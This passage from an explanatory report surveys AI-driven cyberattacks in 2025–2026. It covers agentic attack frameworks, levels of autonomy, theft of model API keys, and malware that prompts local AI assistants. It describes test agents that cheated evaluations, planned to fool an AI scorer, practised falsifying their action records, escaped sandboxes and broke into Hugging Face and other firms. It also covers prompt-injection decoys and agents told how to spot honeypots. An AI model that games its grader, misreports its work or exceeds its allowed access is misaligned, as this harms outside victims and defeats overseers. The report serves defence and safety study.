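3. The workers add their findings to a shared record, including passwords that work and routes that failed.
4. The planner reads the record and sets the next tasks.

For example, a worker might find a forgotten website for suppliers with a page that exposes a database password. The planner then has other workers try that password on the company's email and file servers. If the password doesn't work on any of them, the planner returns to the supplier site and picks another route. A human intruder would take the same steps, but more slowly and probably at one company at a time. The operator of a framework can run a separate loop against each of a hundred companies.

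Cheap AI agents also change which systems are worth attacking. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warns that ARTEX does especially well on neglected systems, such as supplier portals, old services and the servers behind phone apps. Few people would spend a day exploring an old portal that probably gives no useful access, but an operator can have an agent do it for very little money.

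### Degrees of autonomy

Companies and journalists call very different attacks "autonomous". It helps to ask who picks the target, who directs the steps and who approves the theft. Four levels are enough to separate the known cases:

| Level | Who picks the target | Who directs the steps | Who approves the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | A person | A person, who gives the model single tasks | A person |
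| Supervised | A person | Agents, which wait for permission at certain points | A person |
| Steered | A person | Agents, which carry on unless a person steps in | Agents, unless a person steps in |
| Unattended | Software, within limits that a person set earlier | Agents | Nobody |

Real attacks don't fit these levels exactly. Investigators can often see what the agents did, but they rarely know whether someone was watching and chose not to interfere.

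### PROMPTSPY

PROMPTSPY, Android malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group described in May 2026, has a small agent module that sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and asks what to tap next. Other malware that operates a phone normally follows a fixed script, such as tapping a button at a certain place on the screen, which fails if the phone has a different layout or language. Secure Blink's *google discovers ai engineered zero day exploit bypassing security stacks* contrasts PROMPTSPY with malware that needs either built-in commands or a human operator.

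PROMPTSPY belongs at the assisted level, even though no person approves the individual taps, because the model decides only how to carry out a small job that the malware's developers chose. The range of decisions left to a model matters more than whether a person is present for each one.

### GTG-1002

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and links to the Chinese state. The hackers built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got into a handful of these organisations.

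Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The agents scanned networks, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted through the data they found. People picked the targets and made decisions at four to six points in each intrusion, which puts these intrusions at the supervised level. For example, people approved the move from scanning to exploitation and the use of stolen credentials to go further into the network. They also decided what data to take.

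The 80 to 90% estimate measures how much of the work the agents did and is weak evidence of who was in control. An operator who makes only five decisions can still stop the attack at any of them. There is no standard way to measure the work in an intrusion. The agents' share might be close to 100% if measured by number of commands, but could be much lower if measured by hours of human effort saved. Anthropic is the only source for the estimate.

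### The ARTEX campaigns

GTG-1002 built its own framework, but attackers can also download ready-made ones. Such frameworks existed before ARTEX, which a developer using the name Autumn-27 published on GitHub in July 2026. According to the FBI, criminals and spies were using it by August. The developer said the tool was for authorised testing and took it down on 8 October, after reports of abuse.

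ARTEX kept spreading after its developer removed the original. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a search that found 8,427 ARTEX control consoles on the open internet between June and late November. About 90% of them first appeared after the removal. Security researchers and legitimate testers run some of these consoles, so the number of attackers is unknown, but copies were clearly easy to get.

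Both criminals and spies have used ARTEX. The FBI describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which criminals stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six hacking groups that have used it to scan networks, attack passwords and exploit web applications. In Microsoft's view, the groups used it to speed up work they were already doing.

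#### Storm-0940

One of Microsoft's six is Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how the group used ARTEX to attack ConnectWise, which sells software to companies that manage other firms' computers. ConnectWise's programs had their own logins, called application identities, for customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. By taking over these identities, the hackers could enter customers' systems without deceiving the customers' staff.

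The agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants (a tenant is one organisation's area of Microsoft's cloud). The Hacker News reports that in several attacks the group gained high-level access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

Accounts differ on whether the agents broke into all 2,250 tenants. The FBI says that the compromise "enabled access" to that many, which suggests they did. According to Windows Forum's *Storm-0940 Used ConnectWise Apps to Target 2,250 Microsoft 365 Tenants, Microsoft Says* (2026), Microsoft's own report was narrower than headlines about 2,250 hacked tenants. The safer reading is that the agents tried to break into 2,250 tenants and succeeded with fewer.

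#### Vapor Panda

*VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), by the security company CrowdStrike, gives the fullest account of an ARTEX operation. Vapor Panda, CrowdStrike's name for a China-based espionage group, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in the 11 days from 17 October. The targets listed in The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) include foreign ministries on several continents, telephone companies and 19 American organisations in fields such as defence, semiconductors and nuclear energy.

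CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had planted malware at nine of the 200 targets and saw attempts to guess or test passwords at at least 12 others. Nine footholds in 11 days is a good result for a small team running many attacks at once, although a success rate under 5% would be poor for a team that spent weeks on each target.

The true number of break-ins may be much higher. Trent cites comments in the press that about 70% of the targets, or roughly 140 organisations, showed confirmed or moderate-confidence evidence of intrusion. This figure and the lower one could both be right if the agents got a login or some data at many organisations and planted malware at few, but "moderate confidence" leaves considerable uncertainty.

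CrowdStrike learned all this partly because the group's ARTEX server intermittently exposed its files, including transcripts of the agents' work. In messages labeled "human instruction" in Chinese, the operator told the agents, for example, to extract administrators' passwords or to write a web shell, a small program that lets an intruder send commands to a web server. In one case the operator supplied login keys that their owner had not changed since 2022, and the agents used them to pose as an administrator and read people's email.

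Between such messages, the agents continued to run more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with about 40 for a person at a keyboard. This seems to be the steered level. In any single intrusion, though, the operator may have been about as involved as the people behind GTG-1002. The number of targets changed more, rising from about 30 to over 200.

Running so many agents takes a lot of computing. In one intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffolding has to send it the goal, the relevant findings and the latest results each time. At 100,000 tokens per call, 1.4 billion tokens would be 14,000 calls. Reading them would cost $140 at an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, or $7,000 at $5 per million. For 200 intrusions of the same size, the total would be $28,000 or $1.4 million.

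The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on attackers' ARTEX servers and gave low cost as one reason. Vapor Panda used DeepSeek together with a commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

#### Other frameworks and the skill they require

ARTEX has several rivals. Zorz (2026), in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, reports that Chinese-linked hackers used one called CyberStrikeAI. Google's analysts saw a hacker use another, Cairn, during an intrusion in the American aerospace industry, and saw someone else scan organisations across Asia with a modified version of PentAGI. In these cases the frameworks automated separate steps of an attack, which puts them nearer the assisted level.

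Criminals have also used agents they assembled themselves. CyberInsider reports that Google found one criminal who had used several agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours. Business of Tech's *The Intruder Left A Report* (2026) describes a ransomware attack that one person ran with a set of agents, from first scan to extortion, in less than ten hours. Unit 42, which investigated the attack, estimated that a human crew would have needed about two weeks. The attacker also left the victim an eighty-page audit of its security.

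The FBI believes that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run sophisticated attacks, which is plausible because the operator can state a goal in a sentence. But the best-documented users are experienced spies, and Vapor Panda's operator knew which passwords to ask for and which old keys might still work. The cases are much stronger evidence that agents increase a skilled attacker's output than that they replace the skill.

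### exploit_agent

In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on a framework that its analysts named exploit_agent. The framework turns security updates into attacks (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). The analysts found it, along with data from victims, on a server that its owner had left exposed.

When a vendor fixes a flaw, anyone can compare the old code with the new. For example, if an update to a shop's website software adds a login check before showing a customer's orders, the old version evidently lacked that check, and any shop that has not installed the update will show orders to strangers. exploit_agent continuously makes such comparisons for popular web applications. Its models infer the flaw from the change and write an exploit, which the framework runs automatically.

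An n-day is a flaw that already has a public fix. Google's analysts think attackers may find it more efficient to use models on n-days than to look for zero-days, because there is less code to study and the update points to the mistake. This can leave defenders little time to install the update. In late August, the maker of the PaperCut print-management software disclosed two flaws, and researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, attackers who probably also used models began a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations. They took control of one organisation's whole network within minutes.

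The people behind exploit_agent probably speak Russian, since the comments in its code are in that language. One comment is an instruction to enter the keys for the AI models "right here, not in the chat". That sounds like a coding assistant addressing its user, so a model may have written parts of the framework. Judging by the stolen data, the attackers seem to have been interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google's analysts did not name a group or a state.

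*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the analysts believe this was the first attack that AI ran from start to finish with no person involved. It is the strongest candidate for the unattended level among attacks on real victims. However, Otto quotes a narrower statement from Google's report, that attackers used the tools to fully automate "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". The server also held scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and removing rival hackers' web shells, but their presence does not show whether an agent or a person ran them.

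Google's claim of a "first" is also open to challenge. In August, Security Arsenal's *Hermes AI-Driven Espionage, N4D go-titan & Supply Chain Credential Theft* (2026) described what it called a fully unattended attack on Thailand's finance ministry, in which an agent chose and combined exploits, some for flaws up to nine years old. A month earlier, Huntress (2026) described JADEPUFFER, a ransomware agent that broke into a security researchers' sandbox, stole credentials and encrypted a database with no operator directing it. Security Arsenal also relays a report by the Israeli firm Dream that eight agents spent about four days inside a Taiwanese government network with minimal human oversight.

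Google's analysts may not count an attack on a sandbox, or one with "minimal" oversight, since that still involves some oversight. The Thai case is harder to exclude. But in September, after the report on that case came out, Google said it had not observed a fully autonomous pipeline used against real targets, so exploit_agent may be the first that Google itself has seen.

### Google's claim and the government warnings

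Two US agencies issued warnings within weeks of Google's report. On 30 November, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including police and other law enforcement bodies. The current US administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind, so the title does not indicate how capable the attackers' models are.

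Both warnings give few details. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that a CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. CISA also did not separate attempts from successful break-ins. The FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The warnings establish that such attacks have reached American government bodies, but not how many succeeded.

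The FBI calls these attacks "largely automated", and The Hacker News says that people chose the targets and oversaw the work in the campaigns documented so far. This appears to contradict Google, which less than three weeks earlier had reported an attack without any human involvement.

The claims mostly do not conflict, because they concern different attacks. The government warnings deal mainly with ARTEX and similar frameworks, the evidence of human direction comes from campaigns such as Vapor Panda's, and Google's claim is about exploit_agent. Google also makes this distinction. *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), which it published in October, calls the intrusions with such frameworks "highly-automated", while the November report uses "fully" for exploit_agent.

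Only the general statement in The Hacker News is hard to reconcile with Google's, and much of that disagreement is over what counts as human involvement. Somebody set up exploit_agent, paid for its models and probably directed it at French websites. Some readers may count this as a person choosing the target, but Google's analysts seem to count only what happens after the system starts. On the scale above, exploit_agent is unattended even if a person chose the country, because software picked the individual sites and nobody had to approve an exploit before it ran.

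Proving that no person took part is also difficult. A configuration file can show that a framework was able to run alone, but its operator might still have checked the results every evening and restarted it when it got stuck. The evidence that nobody ever helped exploit_agent is therefore necessarily weaker than the evidence that it could attack without help, which seems strong.

For victims, whether a person is watching the agents may matter less than the argument over "first" suggests. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports CISA's view that the frameworks make attacks faster and more numerous but don't change attackers' techniques or the flaws they exploit. If Storm-0940's agents enter a company in three hours, the company has about the same short time to react whether or not somebody in China is watching them.

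### Noise, invented results and failed exploits

Agents leave a lot of traces. Trying another password or web page takes them almost no effort, so they try far more than a careful person would. The FBI lists other signs, such as failed requests that are retried with slight changes within moments, newly found credentials that are used immediately, and new accounts that appear within seconds. Some ARTEX traffic contains the name "artex". Otto and Riley both report Google's view that the frameworks are noisy, which for now makes them easier to detect.

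The alerts an AI agent sets off help defenders only if someone responds before the intrusion is over. An agent running 1,500 commands an hour would run 4,500 in a three-hour intrusion. If 1% of them set off an alert, the security team would get 45 alerts in those three hours. A person typing 40 commands an hour would need more than 110 hours to enter the same number, so the team could miss most of the alerts and still catch the intruder on the third day.

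Attackers can also direct the agents' noisy activity to unmonitored computers. Trent reports that at a pharmaceutical company, Vapor Panda's operator told the agents to look for Windows computers without CrowdStrike's security software. Such software can still work well where it is present; the FBI notes that security software blocked ARTEX agents' attempts to move to the servers that control a network's accounts.

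Agents also report false results. Claude reported to GTG-1002's operators that it had obtained credentials, which turned out not to work, and presented public information as secret discoveries. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks because people had to check the results.

The obstacle is smaller where a quick test exposes the error, as when an agent tries a made-up password. JADEPUFFER broke in, stole credentials and encrypted data, and each step produced visible results. But it then wrote a ransom note with a Bitcoin address that is a well-known example from documentation. No error message would have revealed the mistake to the agent, and a victim who paid would have sent the money to the wrong place.

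Many exploits that models write also fail. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used on a large share of websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and Google's analysts think AI probably wrote them. An unattended framework can discard a failed exploit and try again, so a low success rate slows it down without stopping it. Defenders also lose time on the failures, because somebody has to test each published exploit to find out whether it works.

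## AI systems that are both attacker and victim

Some intruders avoid the cost of running attack agents by using a model that somebody else pays for. The owner is then a victim, while the owner's AI system does the attacker's work. An AI system can also be both attacker and victim when malware sends instructions to an AI assistant on the victim's computer, or when a model under test attacks companies it was not told to attack.

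### Stolen access to models

A program identifies itself to a model provider with an API key, a long secret string. Whoever has the key can use the model, and the provider charges the key's owner for every token. Many providers set no spending limit by default, so the owner may learn of a theft only when the bill arrives. Sysdig, a cloud security company, calls this kind of theft LLMjacking and dates the first published cases to mid-2024.

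The ten-hour intrusion that left its victim an eighty-page security audit included a theft of this kind. According to Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, the intruder took cloud keys from the company's build pipeline and used them to access the company's own AI services, which ran later steps of the attack. The company paid for the computing, and the intruder's requests were hard to tell from the company's normal AI traffic. Unit 42 gives no figure for the bill. Adlam's *AI-Assisted Intrusion* reports that Unit 42 originally called the case a ransomware attack, then on 3 September corrected this to an intrusion.

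Other victims' losses are better documented. Okta, which sells login software, lists one organisation that lost nearly $1 million, another that lost $600,000 in AI credits, and a software architect billed $25,000. KPMG describes a three-person team in Mexico that normally spent $180 a month. Thieves used its Google Cloud key to run up more than $82,000 in charges in 48 hours, about 38 years of its normal spending. A default setting made this worse because it can let old keys for services such as Maps, including keys already exposed to the public, also use Gemini.

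The largest bills probably come from resale. Unit 42 describes "transfer stations", grey-market services that sell cheap access to leading models and spread their customers' requests over many keys, often stolen ones. In some cases, transfer stations were using stolen credentials within minutes, and the charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped them. Many of the customers are just developers looking for a discount. An intrusion like Vapor Panda's probably uses thousands of dollars' worth at most, so a company that watches only for enormous bills could easily miss it.

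A spending limit caps the loss from a stolen key. It is less useful if the thief has a developer's whole account, because the thief may then be able to remove the limit and switch off the alerts, according to Unit 42.

### The Nx compromise

Programmers use Nx to build and test large software projects. Attackers published malicious versions of it on 26 August 2025, when it was getting 4.6 million downloads a week on npm, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). The malicious versions stayed up for just over five hours (Kurmi, 2025).

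The malware ran as soon as a developer installed the package. It searched for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets, as such malware usually does. It also checked whether the developer had a command-line AI assistant from Anthropic, Google or Amazon, and used any it found to help look for sensitive files. It then published the stolen data in a new public repository in the developer's GitHub account.

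Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* treats this as a new form of "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted tools already on the victim's machine. An AI assistant is useful for this because it often has permission to read a developer's files, and an attacker can use a single sentence to tell it what to look for. The Nx malware was already running on the machine, so it could prompt the assistant directly, as the user would, instead of hiding instructions in a document. A model trained to distrust documents would therefore not necessarily have resisted.

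Hive Pro's *s1ngularity Nx Supply Chain Attack* counts more than 1,700 affected users and 6,700 exposed private repositories. These totals include the damage done by ordinary code, so they don't show how much the assistants contributed. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* adds that the malware collected API keys for AI tools, which thieves could use or sell.

### How OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face

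In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test whether GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release could turn known flaws into working exploits. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards its customers' models have. Agents in the test exploited flaws in the software around them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing models and datasets.

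OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions. Many had little chance of succeeding honestly. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from that group.

Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

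METR's account of the motive differs from OpenAI's. The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret texts that count as proof of success, but they expected an AI judge to read their records and reject any text obtained in the wrong way. So they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such judge, so the agents could have submitted the texts and received full marks without breaking into anything.

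If METR is right, securing the answers better would not have removed the agents' motive. Its account is hard to dismiss because it draws on about 1,300 records that include the agents' reasoning. But the researchers had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and they warn that its summaries may be too charitable to the agents.

### What the agents reached and who noticed

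The agents found Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed on the internet and used them together with flaws in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets, copied four private code repositories and obtained passwords for internal services. They went from running code on one machine to administrative control in several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets.

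Most of the agents' roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini also reports that the models broke into four accounts on four public services, and that OpenAI said it would notify the owners.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to sort security alerts and found the intrusion when several alerts together pointed to a break-in. It then tried to analyse the attack log with commercial models, but they refused because the log was full of real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. When it announced the breach on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible.

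OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Two days later, an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems started an investigation, and on 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, which connected the cases.

There had been earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. Another alert on 5 July led them to rebuild one service. The tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the agents got into Hugging Face's machines.

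After the attack, which took place over a weekend, Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI shut down the research model, put several independent barriers around its tests and added decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. It also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI built and tested the monitoring knowing what the agents had done. Its staff are now expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

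### Incidents at other developers

The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. At the end of July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins. In August, Anthropic found a fourth in records that its first search had missed. All four happened during exercises in which Claude had to capture a secret text. Irregular, an outside partner, built the exercises. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

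| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into its database | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Concluded that it was in a simulation and carried on |
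| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

The two companies that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Meta and Google have since confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Gemini had broken into three companies.

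### Misalignment, persistence or poor isolation

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment (behaviour at odds with what people want from a model). Claude had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which supported that view. In September, however, Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned.

The change is based largely on experiments with Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model from points in the original record and edited what it saw. Stronger signs that the targets were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the earlier context were also much more likely to judge the output real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a way that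 let it continue, and had been reckless about the consequences.

Outside experts put more weight on the testing conditions. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Stephen Casper of Harvard says the OpenAI test appeared to be neither well isolated nor well monitored, and Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur, says the company should probably have cut it off from the outside world entirely. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its own incidents. But models also behave differently under the same conditions, which isolation can't explain. In a simulated copy of the malicious-package case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on the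 real internet.

OpenAI also calls its models' behaviour misaligned, but describes the incident as an outlier caused by impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. The longer its agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to join the message board. But persistence alone doesn't explain the break-in, because an agent can keep trying while staying within its instructions. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for probing systems outside their task, and that this probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. On that evidence, the models had learned some of the behaviour in training.

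Alan Woodward, a security professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the agent had not gone rogue, since it did what it was asked and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. METR's findings support Hobbhahn's view. The instructions limited agents to one flaw, and the agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of bounds before they joined it. Some also practised falsifying records of their actions, apparently to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The agents do seem to have taken some care to avoid damage. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini that every potentially destructive cloud command he saw was only a trial run.

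Misalignment explains the models' behaviour, and poor isolation let it reach outsiders. Most of the responsibility for both seems to lie with the developers, who trained the models, removed the safeguards and chose the tests. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it were solely responsible, although the set-up failed through a misunderstanding with Irregular. The victims had weaknesses, such as exposed credentials, but they had not agreed to take part in a test. Two members of the US Congress cited the Hugging Face breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the bill would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems.

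### Decoys for attacking agents

Defenders can also mislead an attacker's AI agent. A honeypot is a fake system with no legitimate use, so anyone who touches it is suspect. Security teams have long used honeypots against people. Since late 2024, researchers have added text to them written for AI agents, a defensive use of prompt injection. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) credits Reworr and Volkov with decoys that get an agent to reveal itself, and Pasquini and colleagues with decoys that make an agent sabotage its own attack.

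*AgentTrap* (2026) tested a decoy that changes its responses as the attack develops. Eight attacking agents faced a web application that had one real flaw and one decoy. Attacks on the real flaw succeeded 95.8% of the time without a defence and 79.2% of the time with AgentTrap. An attacker who could make two independent attempts against AgentTrap would succeed at least once about 96% of the time, which is about the success rate of a single attempt without a defence. The decoy therefore did little to block attacks, but it could still be useful as an alarm if somebody responds before the second attempt.

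Attackers can prepare their agents for decoys. In tests of *Rouxii* (2026), an attacking agent correctly identified common honeypots 19% of the time, and 97% of the time when its instructions explained what clues to look for. The clues were present in both cases, so the difference came from the instructions. A defender who tests a honeypot only against unprepared agents will probably overrate it. Developers are also training models to resist prompt injection, which helps protect attackers' agents from planted text.

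*Optional Traps* (2026) therefore uses only ordinary fake files and a fake credential that raises an alert when someone tries it, with no hidden instructions. This approach should depend less on which model the attacker runs. The paper also points out that few studies compare decoys with an equally well-protected system that has none, so it is often unclear how much of the benefit comes from the deception.

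Sabotaging an attacker's agent, unlike setting off a silent alarm, risks harming a third party because the agent may be running on someone else's computer. OpenAI's agents launched part of their attack from a cloud workspace they had taken over from a customer of the hosting company Modal, and a counterattack there could have damaged the customer's work.

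## What the counts of AI-assisted attacks show

Individual cases show what attackers can do with AI, but not how common such attacks are. The available counts come from a ledger of published cases, an AI company's record of the users it banned, and security firms' data on break-ins of every kind. None of them gives the share of all cyberattacks that use AI. Measuring that share would require a representative sample of attacks, and investigators often can't tell whether an attack involved AI.

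### The AI Hacking Incidents ledger

By 17 November 2026, *AI Hacking Incidents* listed 289 operations since January 2023 in which attackers used AI or credibly seem to have. Its entries come from AI providers, security firms, governments and the press.

| Year | Published cases | Cases where AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
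| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

AI did attack work in 92 cases. Of these, 67 are listed in the ledger as semi-autonomous, and in 25 AI ran the attack on its own. In the other 197 cases, AI only assisted a person, for example by cloning a voice.

The ledger also grades the evidence that AI played a part:

- **Confirmed (146 cases):** the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator says so and has evidence such as recovered prompts.
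- **Strong (110 cases):** a credible security firm or agency infers it from traces, such as code that looks as if a model wrote it.
- **Suspected (33 cases):** AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin or second-hand, or consists of the attacker's own claim.

Even a confirmed case may depend on one organisation's word. Only 57 of the 289 cases have two or more independent publishers.

The totals are a poor measure of the damage attackers do. Each operation counts once, so the failed attempt to impersonate Ferrari's chief executive with a cloned voice counts as much as the $25.6 million Arup fraud. The totals also depend on when companies decide to publish. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly disclosed that five state-backed groups had used ChatGPT, and those groups make up five of that year's 27 cases.

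Some of the growth since 2024 probably reflects greater attention to AI. The ledger may also undercount older cases more than recent ones. Miessler built it over a few weeks in autumn 2026 (*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, 2026), so older cases had to come from a search of past reports.

Uneven reporting is less likely to explain the change in what AI does in these attacks. An attack carried out by AI would have been major news in 2024, so the absence of any such report from that year is fairly good evidence that these attacks were very rare. The 45% figure for 2026 may still overstate their share of all AI-assisted attacks, because an intrusion by AI agents is more newsworthy than a phishing email polished by a chatbot.

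Miessler also tracks 154 open-source attack frameworks built around AI agents. Published reports link 14 of them to real attacks by 26 groups, and link seven to confirmed breaches. Most have no known criminal use, though a few have spread widely.

### What banned Claude users asked for

An AI company can see requests that never lead to a published attack. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, summarised what each had done with Claude and matched the activity to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK.

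| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software or other defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of these users wanted help preparing tools, and only 54 used Claude to move through a victim's network. The figures partly reflect the product, since 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, which is made for programming, and someone who wanted a cloned voice would have used a different product.

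Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three components: how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas instead multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one of them makes the result zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack fails if any one of the three is missing.

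Anthropic wanted to know which accounts deserved attention, including those that had not yet harmed anyone. As a simplified example, suppose each component is scored out of 10. A user with clear criminal intent (8) gets Claude to write working malware (9), but nobody has found a victim (0). Multiplying gives zero, the same score as a harmless user, while adding gives 17 out of 30. Adding also gives a nonzero score to a beginner who produces a self-spreading exploit by accident, with no clear intent to harm. The drawback is that a high score doesn't mean an attack is likely to succeed.

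The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. Users' requests also shifted modestly. Finding accounts on a victim's network became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while developing tools and other capabilities became 12% less common.

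Nearly all users rated "medium or higher" seem to be rated medium. In an earlier version of the data, covering 793 users over 11 months, less than 1% rated high or critical, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). Verizon describes what goes into the rating differently, so it may not be the same score. If it is, the rise reflects many low-risk users becoming medium-risk, not a surge in the most dangerous group.

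The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk user, but this is partly circular because their scoring weights such techniques most heavily. The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. GTG-1002, the espionage group that built a framework around Claude Code, scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more.

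### Break-ins with and without AI

Verizon, an American telecoms company, collects data on break-ins from nearly a hundred contributors, including investigators, police and insurers. Its 2026 report covers more than 31,000 security incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, of which more than 22,000 were confirmed data breaches. The report gives a much broader picture of cybercrime than the ledger, but its incident data can't show which breaches involved AI, so Verizon compared that data with Anthropic's data on banned users.

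When those users sought help getting into a victim's systems, 44% of the techniques involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting vulnerabilities. Phishing started only 16% of actual breaches, the same share as a year earlier. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. But phishing's share would also have stayed the same if breaches of every kind had doubled.

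The totals also cannot show whether phishing breaches became more common, because they depend on what contributors send Verizon. The previous edition covered 12,195 breaches, according to ASIS International, so the number rose by more than 80% in a year. A new contributor with a large archive would raise the number even if crime had not changed.

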